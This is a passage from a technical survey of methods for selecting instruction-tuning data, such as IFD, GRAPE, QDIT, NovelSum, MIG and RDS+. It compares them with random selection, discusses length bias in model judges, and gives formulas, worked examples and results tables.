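IFD favours examples on which the instruction gives the student little help, while GRAPE favours responses to which the student assigns high probability. Experiments with both methods show that high loss alone is a very poor basis for selecting examples, even though their recommendations seem opposed. In the Superfiltering experiments, a model trained on the 5% of Alpaca with the highest perplexity had a loss rate against the full-data model 74 percentage points higher than its win rate, a far worse result than random selection gave. In GRAPE's experiments, training on the least probable responses also gave worse results than training on random ones for all three students.

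The two methods usually make different decisions, as Zhang and colleagues point out. IFD picks among instructions, each with its response attached. GRAPE keeps every instruction and picks among the responses. These invented losses show where that leaves them:

| Instruction | Response | Loss with instruction | Loss alone | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelt sentence | A. The corrected sentence | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
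| | B. The same, with notes on each change | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.38 |
| Write a story about a lighthouse | C. A story in plain prose | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| | D. A story in archaic verse | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.90 |

GRAPE keeps A and C. A developer who then applied IFD to those two would keep C, a demanding task with an answer in a style the student can learn, so the two methods are compatible when used in this order. If the developer instead applied IFD to all four, D would come first. The methods then conflict, because they rank C and D differently as answers to the same request.

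The evidence on that narrower question is divided. GRAPE's results support choosing the probable response. In Xu and colleagues' data, where every teacher answered the same instructions, the average IFD of a teacher's responses predicted the students' results better than the students' perplexity did (correlations of 0.84 and 0.43). If higher IFD counts as better there, as it normally does, that supports choosing D. But those results came entirely from model judges, and longer responses probably raise both the IFD and the judge's score. GRAPE's results deserve more weight because its tests included mathematics and programming.

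Results at the extremes suggest that the most useful examples are moderately probable under the model being trained. Training on facts the model half knew worked better than training on facts it always got right, and self-written solutions, which are about as probable as responses can be, made students worse. On reasoning data, *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) likewise found that low-perplexity examples worked better than random ones, but it warns against minimizing perplexity. No study has found the best level for a general pool, and that level may change as the student improves. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a student with 0.6 billion parameters got its most useful training signal from correct answers in its own style, while on one of two tests a student with 1.7 billion parameters got a more useful signal from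 a larger outside model.

Combining the two scores wouldn't filter out every bad example. A reply to the lighthouse request that is vague enough to suit almost any request might have a loss of 0.90 after the instruction and 0.95 without it. GRAPE would choose it over both stories because it is the most probable, and its IFD of 0.95 would put it at the top of the pool. To reject it, a developer needs to check whether the response follows the instruction.

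## Why can a set of good examples be a poor training set?

A grader's highest-scoring examples can be near-copies of each other or all come from one kind of task, so selecting by score alone can produce a poor training set. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) notes that diversity mainly describes sets rather than single examples, so it needs its own measures. Combining a diversity measure with a quality score usually produces a better model than using the quality score alone. But researchers measure diversity in many ways, and a measure that predicts results well for one base model can predict them poorly for another.

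Suppose a developer has room for three of five examples. Three are cover letters for a nurse, a teacher and a chef, which a judge scores 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 out of 1. The fourth converts a recipe to metric units and scores 0.80, and the last repairs a database query and scores 0.70. Assume the first example of a task raises the tuned model's test score by 2 points, and each further example of that task adds only 0.5. Choosing the three examples the judge scored highest, the letters, raises the test score by 3 points. Choosing the nurse's letter, the recipe and the query raises it by 6, although the judge's average score for them is only 0.82.

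Real filters narrow their training sets too. *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the 3,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT graded highest with 3,000 chosen at random. The pairs formed by each instruction's main verb and object, such as "write" and "story", were less varied in the top-graded set. *Train on Validation (ToV)* reports that its method often did better with a mix of top-scoring and random examples than with top-scoring examples alone.

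### Counting tags

One way to measure diversity is to label what each instruction asks for and count the labels. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag each instruction with short descriptions of its intentions, without a fixed list of tags. They dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times and merged variants such as "request for more information" and "information request", which left about 6,600. They measured a set's diversity as the share of all tags it covers, and its complexity as the average number of tags per instruction.

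Their selection method sorts the pool from most tags to fewest and goes down the list, taking a request only if it adds a tag that the current pass hasn't covered. When the list runs out, it starts a new pass, and it repeats this until it has 6,000 examples. The requests it chose from a pool of 306,044 had 16.6 tags on average, compared with 4.5 in the whole pool. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on them scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, against 6.39 for Vicuna, which trained on about 125,000 conversations. The difference is about as large as the judge's variation between runs, but the training set was about a twentieth of the size.

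Lu and colleagues also varied coverage and complexity separately. When they kept complexity at about five tags per request, scores rose with coverage overall but hardly changed between 50% and 90%. A random sample of 6,000 examples covered 71.9% of the tags, so for a varied pool like this one, a method that raises coverage only moderately may do no better than random selection. When they kept coverage at 100%, models trained on sets with more tags per request tended to score higher. But a request with 16 tags is probably part of a long conversation, so some of that gain may come from length.

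### Distance and coverage

Other measures compare examples' embeddings, which lie close together for similar texts. The simplest adds up the distances between all pairs of examples in a set. It is poor at detecting redundancy, because two clusters that are far apart produce a large total even if each contains only copies of one example.

The Vendi score is roughly a count of the distinct examples in a set:

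$$
\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)
$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between examples, divided by the number of examples. A set of $n$ identical examples scores 1, and a set of $n$ completely unrelated examples scores $n$. If each pair of cover letters has a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair has 0.1, the three letters score 1.34 and the mixed three score 2.97. *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) computes this score from training gradients instead of text embeddings, so two examples count as different if they would change the model in different ways.

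A coverage function compares the chosen set with the pool it came from. Bukharin and colleagues use the facility-location function, which planners use to place warehouses near customers:

$$
d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \operatorname{sim}(a, v)
$$

where $V$ is the pool, $A$ is the chosen set and $\operatorname{sim}$ is the similarity of two instructions' embeddings. In words: for every example in the pool, find the most similar chosen example, then add up these similarities. The three letters score 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 3.2, because they leave the recipe and the query almost uncovered. The mixed three score 4.8 out of a possible 5.

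A large pool has far too many subsets to compare, so Bukharin and colleagues' method, QDIT, builds the set greedily. At every step it adds the example $a$ with the highest value of

$$
f(a \mid A, \alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\big[d(A \cup \{a\}) - d(A)\big] + \alpha\, q(a)
$$

where $q(a)$ is the example's quality score and $\alpha$ sets the balance. At $\alpha = 1$ the method simply ranks examples by quality, and at $\alpha = 0$ it considers only coverage.

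In the example, QDIT picks the nurse's letter first. The teacher's letter would then add only 0.1 to coverage, while the recipe would add 0.9. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the teacher's letter has a value of 0.69 and the recipe 0.83, so QDIT picks the recipe and then the query. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the teacher's letter has a value of 0.86 and the recipe 0.81, and QDIT ends up with all three letters. The right $\alpha$ also depends on the pool, because coverage gains add up over every example in it, while the quality score stays on the same scale.

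Selection takes little compute once the embeddings and quality scores exist. Choosing 10,000 examples took about nine minutes on one A100 chip, and training on them took 48 minutes on eight.

### Average and worst-case results

Bukharin and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on training sets from five pools. Claude 2 compared each model's answers with those of a model tuned on all of Alpaca. In the table, a score of 1 means as many wins as losses, and 2 would mean winning every time. The hardest prompts are the 10% on which a model's answers got the lowest scores from a reward model.

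| Pool, and number chosen | All prompts: random | Quality only | QDIT | Hardest 10%: random | Quality only | QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat, 10,000 | 1.138 | 1.224 | 1.226 | 1.074 | 1.175 | 1.280 |
| LMSYS-Chat, 10,000 | 1.113 | 1.198 | 1.224 | 1.057 | 1.052 | 1.149 |
| Mixed, 10,000 | 0.899 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.940 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| Alpaca, 3,000 | 0.929 | 0.920 | 1.026 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.924 |
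| Dolly, 1,000 | 0.640 | 0.710 | 0.739 | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.742 |

QDIT beat quality-only selection on average in all five pools, though its lead on UltraChat was negligible. On the hardest prompts, it did better in four of the five. Bukharin and colleagues report improvements of 4.2% on average and 6.3% in the worst case, and conclude that diversity mainly prevents bad failures. They also warn that selecting by quality alone can give worse results than random selection in the worst cases. This happened in two pools, though the difference in one was only 0.005.

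Benchmarks with fixed answers give better evidence of that danger. Averaged over six of them, quality-only selection did worse than random selection in three of the five pools, while QDIT did worse only on Alpaca.

One prompt in the study is a request for help making a short video. The quality-only set contained nothing similar, and the model tuned on it just repeated the user's requirements. The QDIT set included a request about making a short video on nutrition, and the model tuned on that set gave usable ideas. This is a single hand-picked case, but in every experiment the QDIT set more often contained the training instruction closest to a test prompt.

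Near-duplicate rules like DEITA's, which Han and Huang also use, are a weaker way to get variety. If the three cover letters had a similarity of 0.85, DEITA's rule would keep them all, because its limit is 0.9. When Bukharin and colleagues replaced their coverage function with such a rule, average results fell slightly and worst-case results were often much worse.

### Which measures predict results

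Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) compared measures of diversity in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*. They built 53 training sets of 10,000 examples each, using different sources and selection rules but no quality scores, and made some sets deliberately repetitive. They tuned Llama 3 8B on each set and tested it on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, then repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 7B with 25 sets. The table shows each measure's correlation with the combined test score, averaged over two kinds of correlation.

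| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Distance to the nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Sum of all distances (cosine) | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Evenness across clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Variety of vocabulary did not predict how well a training set would work. The facility location measure predicted this well for Llama but not for Qwen. Qwen's best training set came from repeatedly adding the example farthest from those already chosen, but facility location scored it below the deliberately repetitive sets. Distance measures instead undervalue sets with many examples from crowded regions such as mathematics and code, where a model can still learn different things from similar-looking examples.

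Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum to avoid both problems. With their chosen settings, it is

$$
\sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\,\sqrt{\sigma(x_j)}\; d(x_i, x_j)
$$

where $d$ is the distance between two examples in the set and $\pi_i(j)$ is 1 if $x_j$ is the nearest neighbour of $x_i$, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. Close neighbours therefore count most, which exposes copies. The factor $\sigma(x_j)$ is large where the pool is dense, so small differences between two algebra problems count for more than equally small differences elsewhere.

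The 0.97 correlation is probably too optimistic. The repetitive sets and the sets from weak sources gave much worse models, and any measure that detects them will correlate well with results. NovelSum is also sensitive to its settings, since dropping the square root lowers the correlation with Llama to 0.76. The 0.90 for Qwen is a better test because it comes from a second model, and no other measure came close to it on Qwen.

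Compared with random selection, choosing examples to maximize NovelSum raised Llama's MT-Bench score from 6.18 to 6.47 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 75.5% to 78.1%. QDIT without its quality term reached only 6.21 and 75.9%. The near-duplicate rule, also used without quality scores, did worse than random selection with Llama but much better than random with Qwen.

These studies also differ in which text they compare. QDIT embeds only the instruction, so it treats two examples with the same request as copies even if their answers are very different. NovelSum embeds the start of the whole example. For this reason, *From Macro to Micro* (2025) varies the diversity of instructions and responses separately.

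Diversity can also matter less than relevance. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 measures of quality and diversity predicted the usefulness of whole datasets in six fields. None was reliable everywhere, and higher scores on some measures went with better results in one setting and worse results in another. The best predictor was the paper's own measure of how closely a dataset resembles a sample from the target field, with average correlations of 0.86 in mathematics and 0.77 in medicine. It was weak in finance and law, where only one of the eight candidate datasets came from the field. A developer with a single target task may therefore do better with a narrow dataset from the right field than with a diverse one.

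### Diminishing returns

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MIG*, combine quality and diversity in one quantity, which they call the information in a set:

$$
E(D) = \sum_k \Big(\sum_{i \in D} s_i\, t_{ik}\Big)^{0.8}
$$

Here $s_i$ is the DEITA score of example $i$, and $t_{ik}$ is how strongly it relates to tag $k$. The exponent makes repetition less valuable. An example that contributes 1 to an unused tag adds 1 to the total, but the same example adds only 0.32 if the tag already has 100. An example also contributes to tags similar to its own, so the method doesn't treat "loop" and "for loop" as separate subjects. As in QDIT, a greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the example with the largest gain.

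Each method selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tulu 3 pool. The scores below give equal weight to six tests with fixed answers and three that a model judges.

| Selection | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.8 | 48.5 | 57.3 |
| #InsTag | 51.2 | 49.9 | 58.5 |
| DEITA | 52.8 | 47.7 | 58.1 |
| QDIT | 53.1 | 48.8 | 58.5 |
| MIG | 55.3 | 51.7 | 59.8 |
| Full pool | 53.6 | – | 57.7 |

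MIG beat random selection by 2.5 to 3.5 points, and with Llama and Qwen it also beat the full pool. With Llama, though, the full pool still led clearly in grade-school mathematics, 83.4 to 72.0. The comparison favours MIG somewhat, because its designers tuned settings such as the number of tags on this pool. MIG also came first on two other pools, but led QDIT by only 0.4 and 1.0 points. On the smaller of these pools, every other method in the comparison did worse than random selection on the tests with fixed answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that DEITA scores and tag counts favour long conversations over mathematics and code, which usually take a single turn.

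Tagging a whole pool is slow, so in *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) replace the tags with features that a small neural network learns from the embeddings. On Qwen3 8B, their method scored 0.98 points above MIG and took about a fifth of the time. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a training set's expected benefit is the sum of a term for average quality and a term for how varied its gradients are. The proof supports combining quality and variety, but it doesn't show that DEITA scores or learned features measure those terms well.

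### Matching the pool or spreading out

MIG selects examples that cover the tags more evenly than the pool does, while a random sample roughly keeps the pool's proportions. *Rethinking Data Selection* defines good coverage as keeping those proportions. It divides the pool into clusters and measures how far a selected set's share of each cluster departs from the pool's. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, larger departures went with lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Random samples always matched the pool best, and they often trained better models than samples chosen for difficulty. The correlations probably overstate the effect of matching the pool, because they combine selected sets that range from 1% to 75% of the data, and larger sets both match the pool better and give the model more to learn from.

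The researchers then made as many clusters as they wanted examples and drew one example at random from each. This rarely beat random selection on the question sets, where a random sample already covers the one task well. It helped more on 50,000 examples from Tulu 3, which cover many subjects. Trained on 5% of them chosen this way, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 62.6 on MMLU, compared with 61.2 for a random 5% and 62.2 for all 50,000. On HumanEval, random selection scored higher at 5%, 36.5 to 31.8, and the cluster method led only from 10% upward. On the question sets, taking the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster instead of a random one brought no improvement.

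## Do selection methods beat random choice and simple rules?

Choosing examples at random takes almost no compute, so a filter is only worth using if it does clearly better. On large, varied pools, most methods that score examples one at a time do no better than random choice, and some do much worse. Keeping the longest responses often works as well as more elaborate methods. Selection has worked best when the developer knows the target task and searches the pool for similar examples, but even then, scoring the pool can take more compute than it saves.

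### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison draws the selected and random training sets from the same pool. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), smaller training sets had seemed to produce better models, but they also came from different versions of the data. The researchers then scored 62,562 reasoning examples for structure and trained one model on the top 15,607 and another on 15,607 random ones. They had predicted that the first model would score more than 2 points higher. It scored 69.5 and the second scored 69.0, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

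The selected and random sets should also be the same size. Beating the full pool is weak evidence for a selection method, because a random subset can sometimes do it too. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), one model averaged 66.8 after training on 10,000 random examples from Alpaca-GPT4 but only 64.0 after training on all 52,000. That model had already been through instruction tuning, so the shorter run may have scored higher only because it degraded the model less. Matching the number of examples isn't quite enough. A thousand long responses contain more tokens than a thousand random ones, so a rule that favours length also gives the model more training.

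Comparing a selection method with random choice requires several random draws. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, drew five random sets of 10,000 examples from the same pool and tuned Llama 3 8B on each. The average scores ranged from 51.6 to 54.0, so a method that beats one random draw by two points may be no better than another draw.

A fair comparison also counts the compute used for selection and accounts for the information each method is given. Methods that select data for a target task are usually given sample questions from the test itself, while random selection uses none.

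### Taking the longest responses

*Long Is More for Alignment* tests one of the simplest possible rules, sorting a pool by response length and keeping the 1,000 longest. It applies the rule to Alpaca and to Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 more complex instructions. The rule selects very different examples than a model grader would. ChatGPT gave most of Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses a 3.5 out of 5, so AlpaGasus would have dropped them.

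GPT-4 compared the tuned models' answers to about 1,000 requests from five test sets. Llama 2 7B did better when trained on Alpaca's longest responses than on the 1,000 that ChatGPT graded highest. The longest responses also beat LIMA, with 46.3% wins and 28.3% losses, though LIMA did better with Llama 2 13B and on benchmarks with fixed answers. The difference between selecting by length and by ChatGPT's grades was less clear on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the comparison model. Length had the higher win rate on Alpaca (3.16% to 2.69%), and ChatGPT's grades had the higher one on Evol-Instruct (4.32% to 4.09%). Those gaps amount to about four and two prompts out of 805.

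These experiments had no random baseline, so they show that selecting by length rivals using a model grader, but not whether either beats random choice. The DEITA experiments offer a little evidence that length does, since the longest responses clearly beat random ones in the weaker of the two pools, but only barely in the stronger one.

Rewriting the responses made a bigger difference than choosing among them. When ChatGPT criticized and rewrote the 1,000 long Alpaca responses, the win rate of Llama 2 7B tuned on them rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, even though the model's answers became slightly shorter.

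### Length bias in model judges

A rule that favours long responses will probably do well with a judge that also favours them. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias by changing only the prompt given to a version of GPT-4 and comparing the results with the model's standard answers. The model won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

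Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits the judge's verdicts with a logistic regression:

$$
\Pr(\text{win on } x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
$$

Here $\Delta_x$ is how much longer the model's answer to instruction $x$ is than the comparison model's, $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences, and $\gamma_x$ is the instruction's difficulty. The regression estimates $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each model. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so additional length has less effect as the difference grows. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the probabilities over all instructions with the length term set to zero.

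A model with $\theta = -0.4$ and $\phi = 1$ whose answers are all one standard deviation longer than the comparison model's has a length term of $\tanh(1) = 0.76$. If we ignore the instruction term, its uncorrected win rate is $\sigma(-0.4 + 0.76) = \sigma(0.36)$, or 59%. Without the length term, the win rate is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%, so the model seemed to be ahead only because its answers were longer.

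With the correction, the GPT-4 model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although this rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The correction can remove credit for real quality, since some answers are longer because they cover more of what the user wanted. It also adjusts only for length, and judges may favour other features, such as lists.

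### How much of the published gains comes from length

The first papers on AlpaGasus, IFD and DEITA came out before this correction existed, so their results include whatever the methods gained from length. There is no general estimate of that gain. Correcting for length removed about three quarters of one of GRAPE's leads on AlpacaEval.

The evidence on IFD is less direct. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used IFD to choose 326,000 examples. The model tuned on them won 57.4% of comparisons on the uncorrected AlpacaEval, while a model tuned on a random sample balanced across sources won 43.2%. But on SQuAD, where the right answer is a short phrase from a passage, the IFD model scored 17.0 and the random one 87.9. SQuAD scoring compares the wording of answers, so a wordy answer can lose points even if it's correct.

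Length bias doesn't explain all of the long-response model's advantage. *Long Is More for Alignment* forced the competing models to write at least 150 tokens, and the judges still preferred the model tuned on long responses. That is weak evidence, because a model that has to continue past its natural stopping point will probably add padding. A better test used prompts to bring the answers to similar lengths and gave the same result. The answers averaged 184 tokens for the long-response model and 197 for the one tuned on all of Alpaca. The researchers also ran a separate study in which people told to ignore length preferred the long-response model to the full-Alpaca one in 71.0% of 425 comparisons.

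Length probably accounts for a large part of many reported gains in win rate, but gains that also appear with human raters or on fixed-answer tests need another explanation.

### Six methods against five random draws

Xia and colleagues, a different team from the designers of LESS, tested six selection methods that don't need an outside model to grade the data. They compared the methods by average score on tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and following checkable instructions. They selected data from two separate pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has about a million mostly model-written examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat has more than 440,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT.

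Besides LESS and IFD, the comparison included SelectIT, which has a model rate each example and accounts for the model's certainty, and a rule that keeps the examples with the highest loss. The other two methods select for variety. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds examples unlike those already chosen, and ZIP tries to pick a set that compresses poorly, since repetitive text compresses well. Each method chose 10,000 examples.

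| Selection | OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | WildChat, Llama 3 8B | WildChat, Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, lowest to highest of five | 51.6–54.0 | 57.0–59.3 | 52.8–54.4 | 58.5–59.6 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 58.0 | 51.2 | 58.7 |
| Highest loss | 47.6 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 59.6 | 52.1 | 59.7 |
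| ZIP | 52.9 | 58.8 | 54.6 | 60.5 |
| Longest in each cluster | 56.2 | 58.2 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Full pool | 57.2 | 59.7 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

The six methods produced 24 results. Five were higher than the best of five random draws, and ten were lower than the worst. A method equivalent to random selection would beat all five draws one time in six, or about four times in 24, so five wins is roughly what we would expect by chance. Ten losses is more than expected, and nine of them came from methods that score examples one at a time.

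Xia and colleagues also ran significance tests and found no method significantly better than random selection. Those tests add little evidence, because they pool scores from benchmarks with very different typical values, which makes a real gain of one or two points nearly impossible to detect.

The weakest methods improved when their selections had to cover every part of the pool. Taking the highest-loss examples within each cluster of OpenHermes, instead of overall, raised Llama 3's average from 47.6 to 52.5. That is still slightly below the 53.0 average from random selection, so clustering mostly undid the harm from selecting by loss.

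The seventh method in the table divides the pool into clusters and selects by token length within each one. With Llama 3, it beat every random draw on both pools. No judge was involved, so a judge's bias toward long answers can't explain the result. With Qwen2, the method made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that weaker base models benefit more from long texts. The long examples may instead have helped Llama 3 by giving it more tokens to learn from, since the comparison matched only the number of examples.

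There are fair objections to some of the replications of the six methods. LESS needs examples of a target task, but here the target was 1,000 random examples from the pool, which gave little guidance for selection. DiverseEvol normally adds examples one at a time, but that would have taken more than a terabyte of memory, so the researchers selected each round's examples all at once. They also left out graders such as AlpaGasus and DEITA because of the cost.

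### Graders on smaller pools

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) did test those graders, along with IFD and choosing the longest responses. Each method selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from Alpaca, Dolly, Flan and Evol-Instruct, and the study compared LLaMA 7B models tuned on these selections with models tuned on three random draws. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, and its lead shrank as the training set grew.

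The ranking of the others changed with the size of the selection. On Dolly, IFD was the best method at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000. Some of this may be noise, because with only 300 AlpacaEval prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of nearly six points either way.

The ranking also depended on the benchmark. Methods with higher win rates on AlpacaEval didn't reliably do better on IFEval, although both are supposed to measure instruction following. Han and Huang (2026) similarly found that IFD beat DEITA on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost to it on the reasoning tasks in BBH.

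One of Diddee and Ippolito's experiments suggests that selection methods find useful examples. They removed every example that any method had chosen and drew random samples from the rest. These samples did worse than the other training sets in most tests. An ordinary random sample contains some of the useful examples too, which may be why it is hard to beat.

They also estimated what each method costs on rented hardware, before any training on the selected examples:

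| Pool | Examples | AlpaGasus-style grading | IFD | DEITA | Training on the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15,000 | $4 | $32 | $10 | $5 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | $13 | $111 | $34 | $16 |
| Flan | 88,000 | $21 | $188 | $57 | $29 |
| Evol-Instruct | 196,000 | $50 | $427 | $130 | $216 |

On three of the four pools, scoring with DEITA cost about twice as much as training on the whole pool. Scoring was cheaper only on Evol-Instruct, where the training estimate looks odd: the pool has about four times as many examples as Alpaca but costs 14 times as much to train on. These figures assume the scores are used for only one model, and reusing them for later models would spread the cost.

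### Searching pools of millions

Most selection studies choose about 10,000 examples from pools of 100,000 to 200,000, far fewer than developers use in practice. To work at a more realistic scale, Ivison and colleagues built pools of 5.8 million and 4.8 million examples from the original sources of two open tuning sets, Tulu 2 and Tulu 3, removing only exact duplicates. Flan and Open Orca make up about 94% of the Tulu 2 pool, so a plain random sample consists almost entirely of those two sources. The researchers therefore also tried balanced random selection, which takes equal numbers from every source until the smaller ones run out.

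The method that did best, RDS+, looks for examples that resemble a target task. It runs each example through the base model and takes the last layer's hidden states, which are lists of numbers that the model computes at each token. It then averages them into one list:

$$
e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}
$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$ and $L$ is the length of the example in tokens. In a three-token text, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens count more because the model reads from left to right, so only the later states reflect most of the text.

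RDS+ does the same for a set of sample questions from the target task, ranging from 8 for grade-school mathematics to 500 for SQuAD. It then cycles through the questions, adding the most similar example still available for each, until the training set is full. When selecting for several tasks at once, it also cycles through the tasks. Averaging the similarity scores over tasks worked worse, apparently because mathematics has higher similarity scores than open requests and so dominates the selection.

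The next table shows averages over seven tests. For the first two columns, the researchers selected 10,000 examples and trained a separate model for each test. For the last column, they evaluated a single model on all seven tests.

| Selection | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
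| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| Small embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Official Tulu 2 mix | – | – | 49.5 |

A larger pool should help a good method by offering more examples to choose from. RDS+ and the small embedding model improved, but selecting by loss or IFD gave worse results, probably because a larger pool also contains more strange examples with extreme scores. Balancing the sources added three points to random selection in the last column and took no computation.

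RDS+ beat balanced random selection by 3.4 points there, and more than half of that came from grade-school mathematics, where it scored 35.2 against 21.8. On the Tulu 3 pool with Llama 3.1 8B, its lead was only 1.4 points (76.1 to 74.7), and it falls to about half a point without the uncorrected AlpacaEval. Half a point is very weak evidence that RDS+ is better, because it was run only once, while the random result is an average of three runs. Both random samples beat the official Tulu 3 mix, which scored 73.3.

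The sample questions may explain some of the advantage too. Ivison and colleagues tested this by replacing them with requests from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts unrelated to most of the tests. RDS+ worked nearly as well on the Tulu 2 pool, with an average of 50.4. But on the Tulu 3 pool it scored 67.3, more than seven points below random selection, and its SQuAD score fell from about 90 to 66.3. RDS+ can therefore seriously hurt performance when the sample questions don't represent the model's intended tasks.

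### When selection repays its cost

Scoring examples takes computing time that could go into training on more of them. By the usual estimate, a model performs about two operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. If all examples are equally long, a developer who skips selection can use the same computation to train on

$$
D_{\text{random}} = D + \frac{n}{N} \cdot \frac{P}{3E}
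$$

random examples, where $D$ is the number a method would select, $P$ is the size of the pool, $E$ is the number of training passes, and $n$ and $N$ are the sizes of the scoring model and the trained model. To select 10,000 examples from 200,000 with a scorer of equal size and two passes, a method has to beat about 43,000 random examples. With a scorer a tenth the size, it has to beat only about 13,000. For LESS, which needs the equivalent of 12 runs per example, the second term is 12 times larger.

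Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, trained more than 600 models to see which methods meet this standard. They compared random selection with LESS, a perplexity method, a small embedding model and BM25, a word-matching formula that search engines use and that needs no neural network. Their pool contained older datasets and human-written examples, and the target tasks were MMLU, BBH and IFEval.

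When Yin and Rush counted only training compute, LESS was consistently the best method. When they also counted the compute used for selection, BM25 and the small embedding model gave the best results for the compute used with trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. LESS and perplexity became worthwhile only when a 7-billion-parameter model selected data for a 70-billion-parameter one. Yin and Rush estimate from fitted curves that the trained model must be about five times larger than the scorer for perplexity to be worthwhile and about ten times larger for LESS. The fivefold figure is an extrapolation, since they trained no models between 13 and 70 billion parameters.

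Reusing the scores makes LESS competitive only for developers who train models for many tasks. If a developer computed gradients once with the 7-billion-parameter model, LESS would match the most efficient alternatives after about 10 different tasks and beat them after 20.

Ivison and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion, finding that RDS+ justifies the compute used for scoring once a developer selects about 326,000 or more of the 5.8 million examples. At that size it did about as well as training on the full pool, and with more than a million examples it did better. They trained for two passes, whereas they describe the earlier study as assuming one, and each extra pass makes scoring a smaller share of total compute. Their formula also counts twice as much compute for scoring as the usual estimate does, and they don't explain why, so they may have understated the efficiency of RDS+.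 Smaller scoring models, even from other families, worked nearly as well.

A developer could also decide jointly how many examples to use and which ones. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) proposes a method for this under a fixed compute limit, on the grounds that the best training set for a short run may not be best for a long one.

### Comparisons from 2026

The ranking of targeted methods has become less clear since RDS+ placed first. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) point out that each method combines a way to measure similarity with a way to pick examples from the measurements. They tested the two parts separately on Llama 2 7B with the Tulu 2 data, selecting 500 to 10,000 examples.

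One study compared similarity measures by sorting the pool into ten bands by similarity to a target task, then training a model on 500 examples from each band. When similarity was measured with LESS's gradients, the loss on the target examples rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. RDS+ showed hardly any pattern, and in one case the farthest band gave the lowest loss. When every measure was used with the same selection rule, in which target examples take turns picking their closest match, LESS had the best test scores on three of five tasks and RDS+ on one. LESS's original rule picks the examples with the highest similarity to any single target example. It usually did worse than the alternatives, probably because the examples it picks match only some of the target questions.

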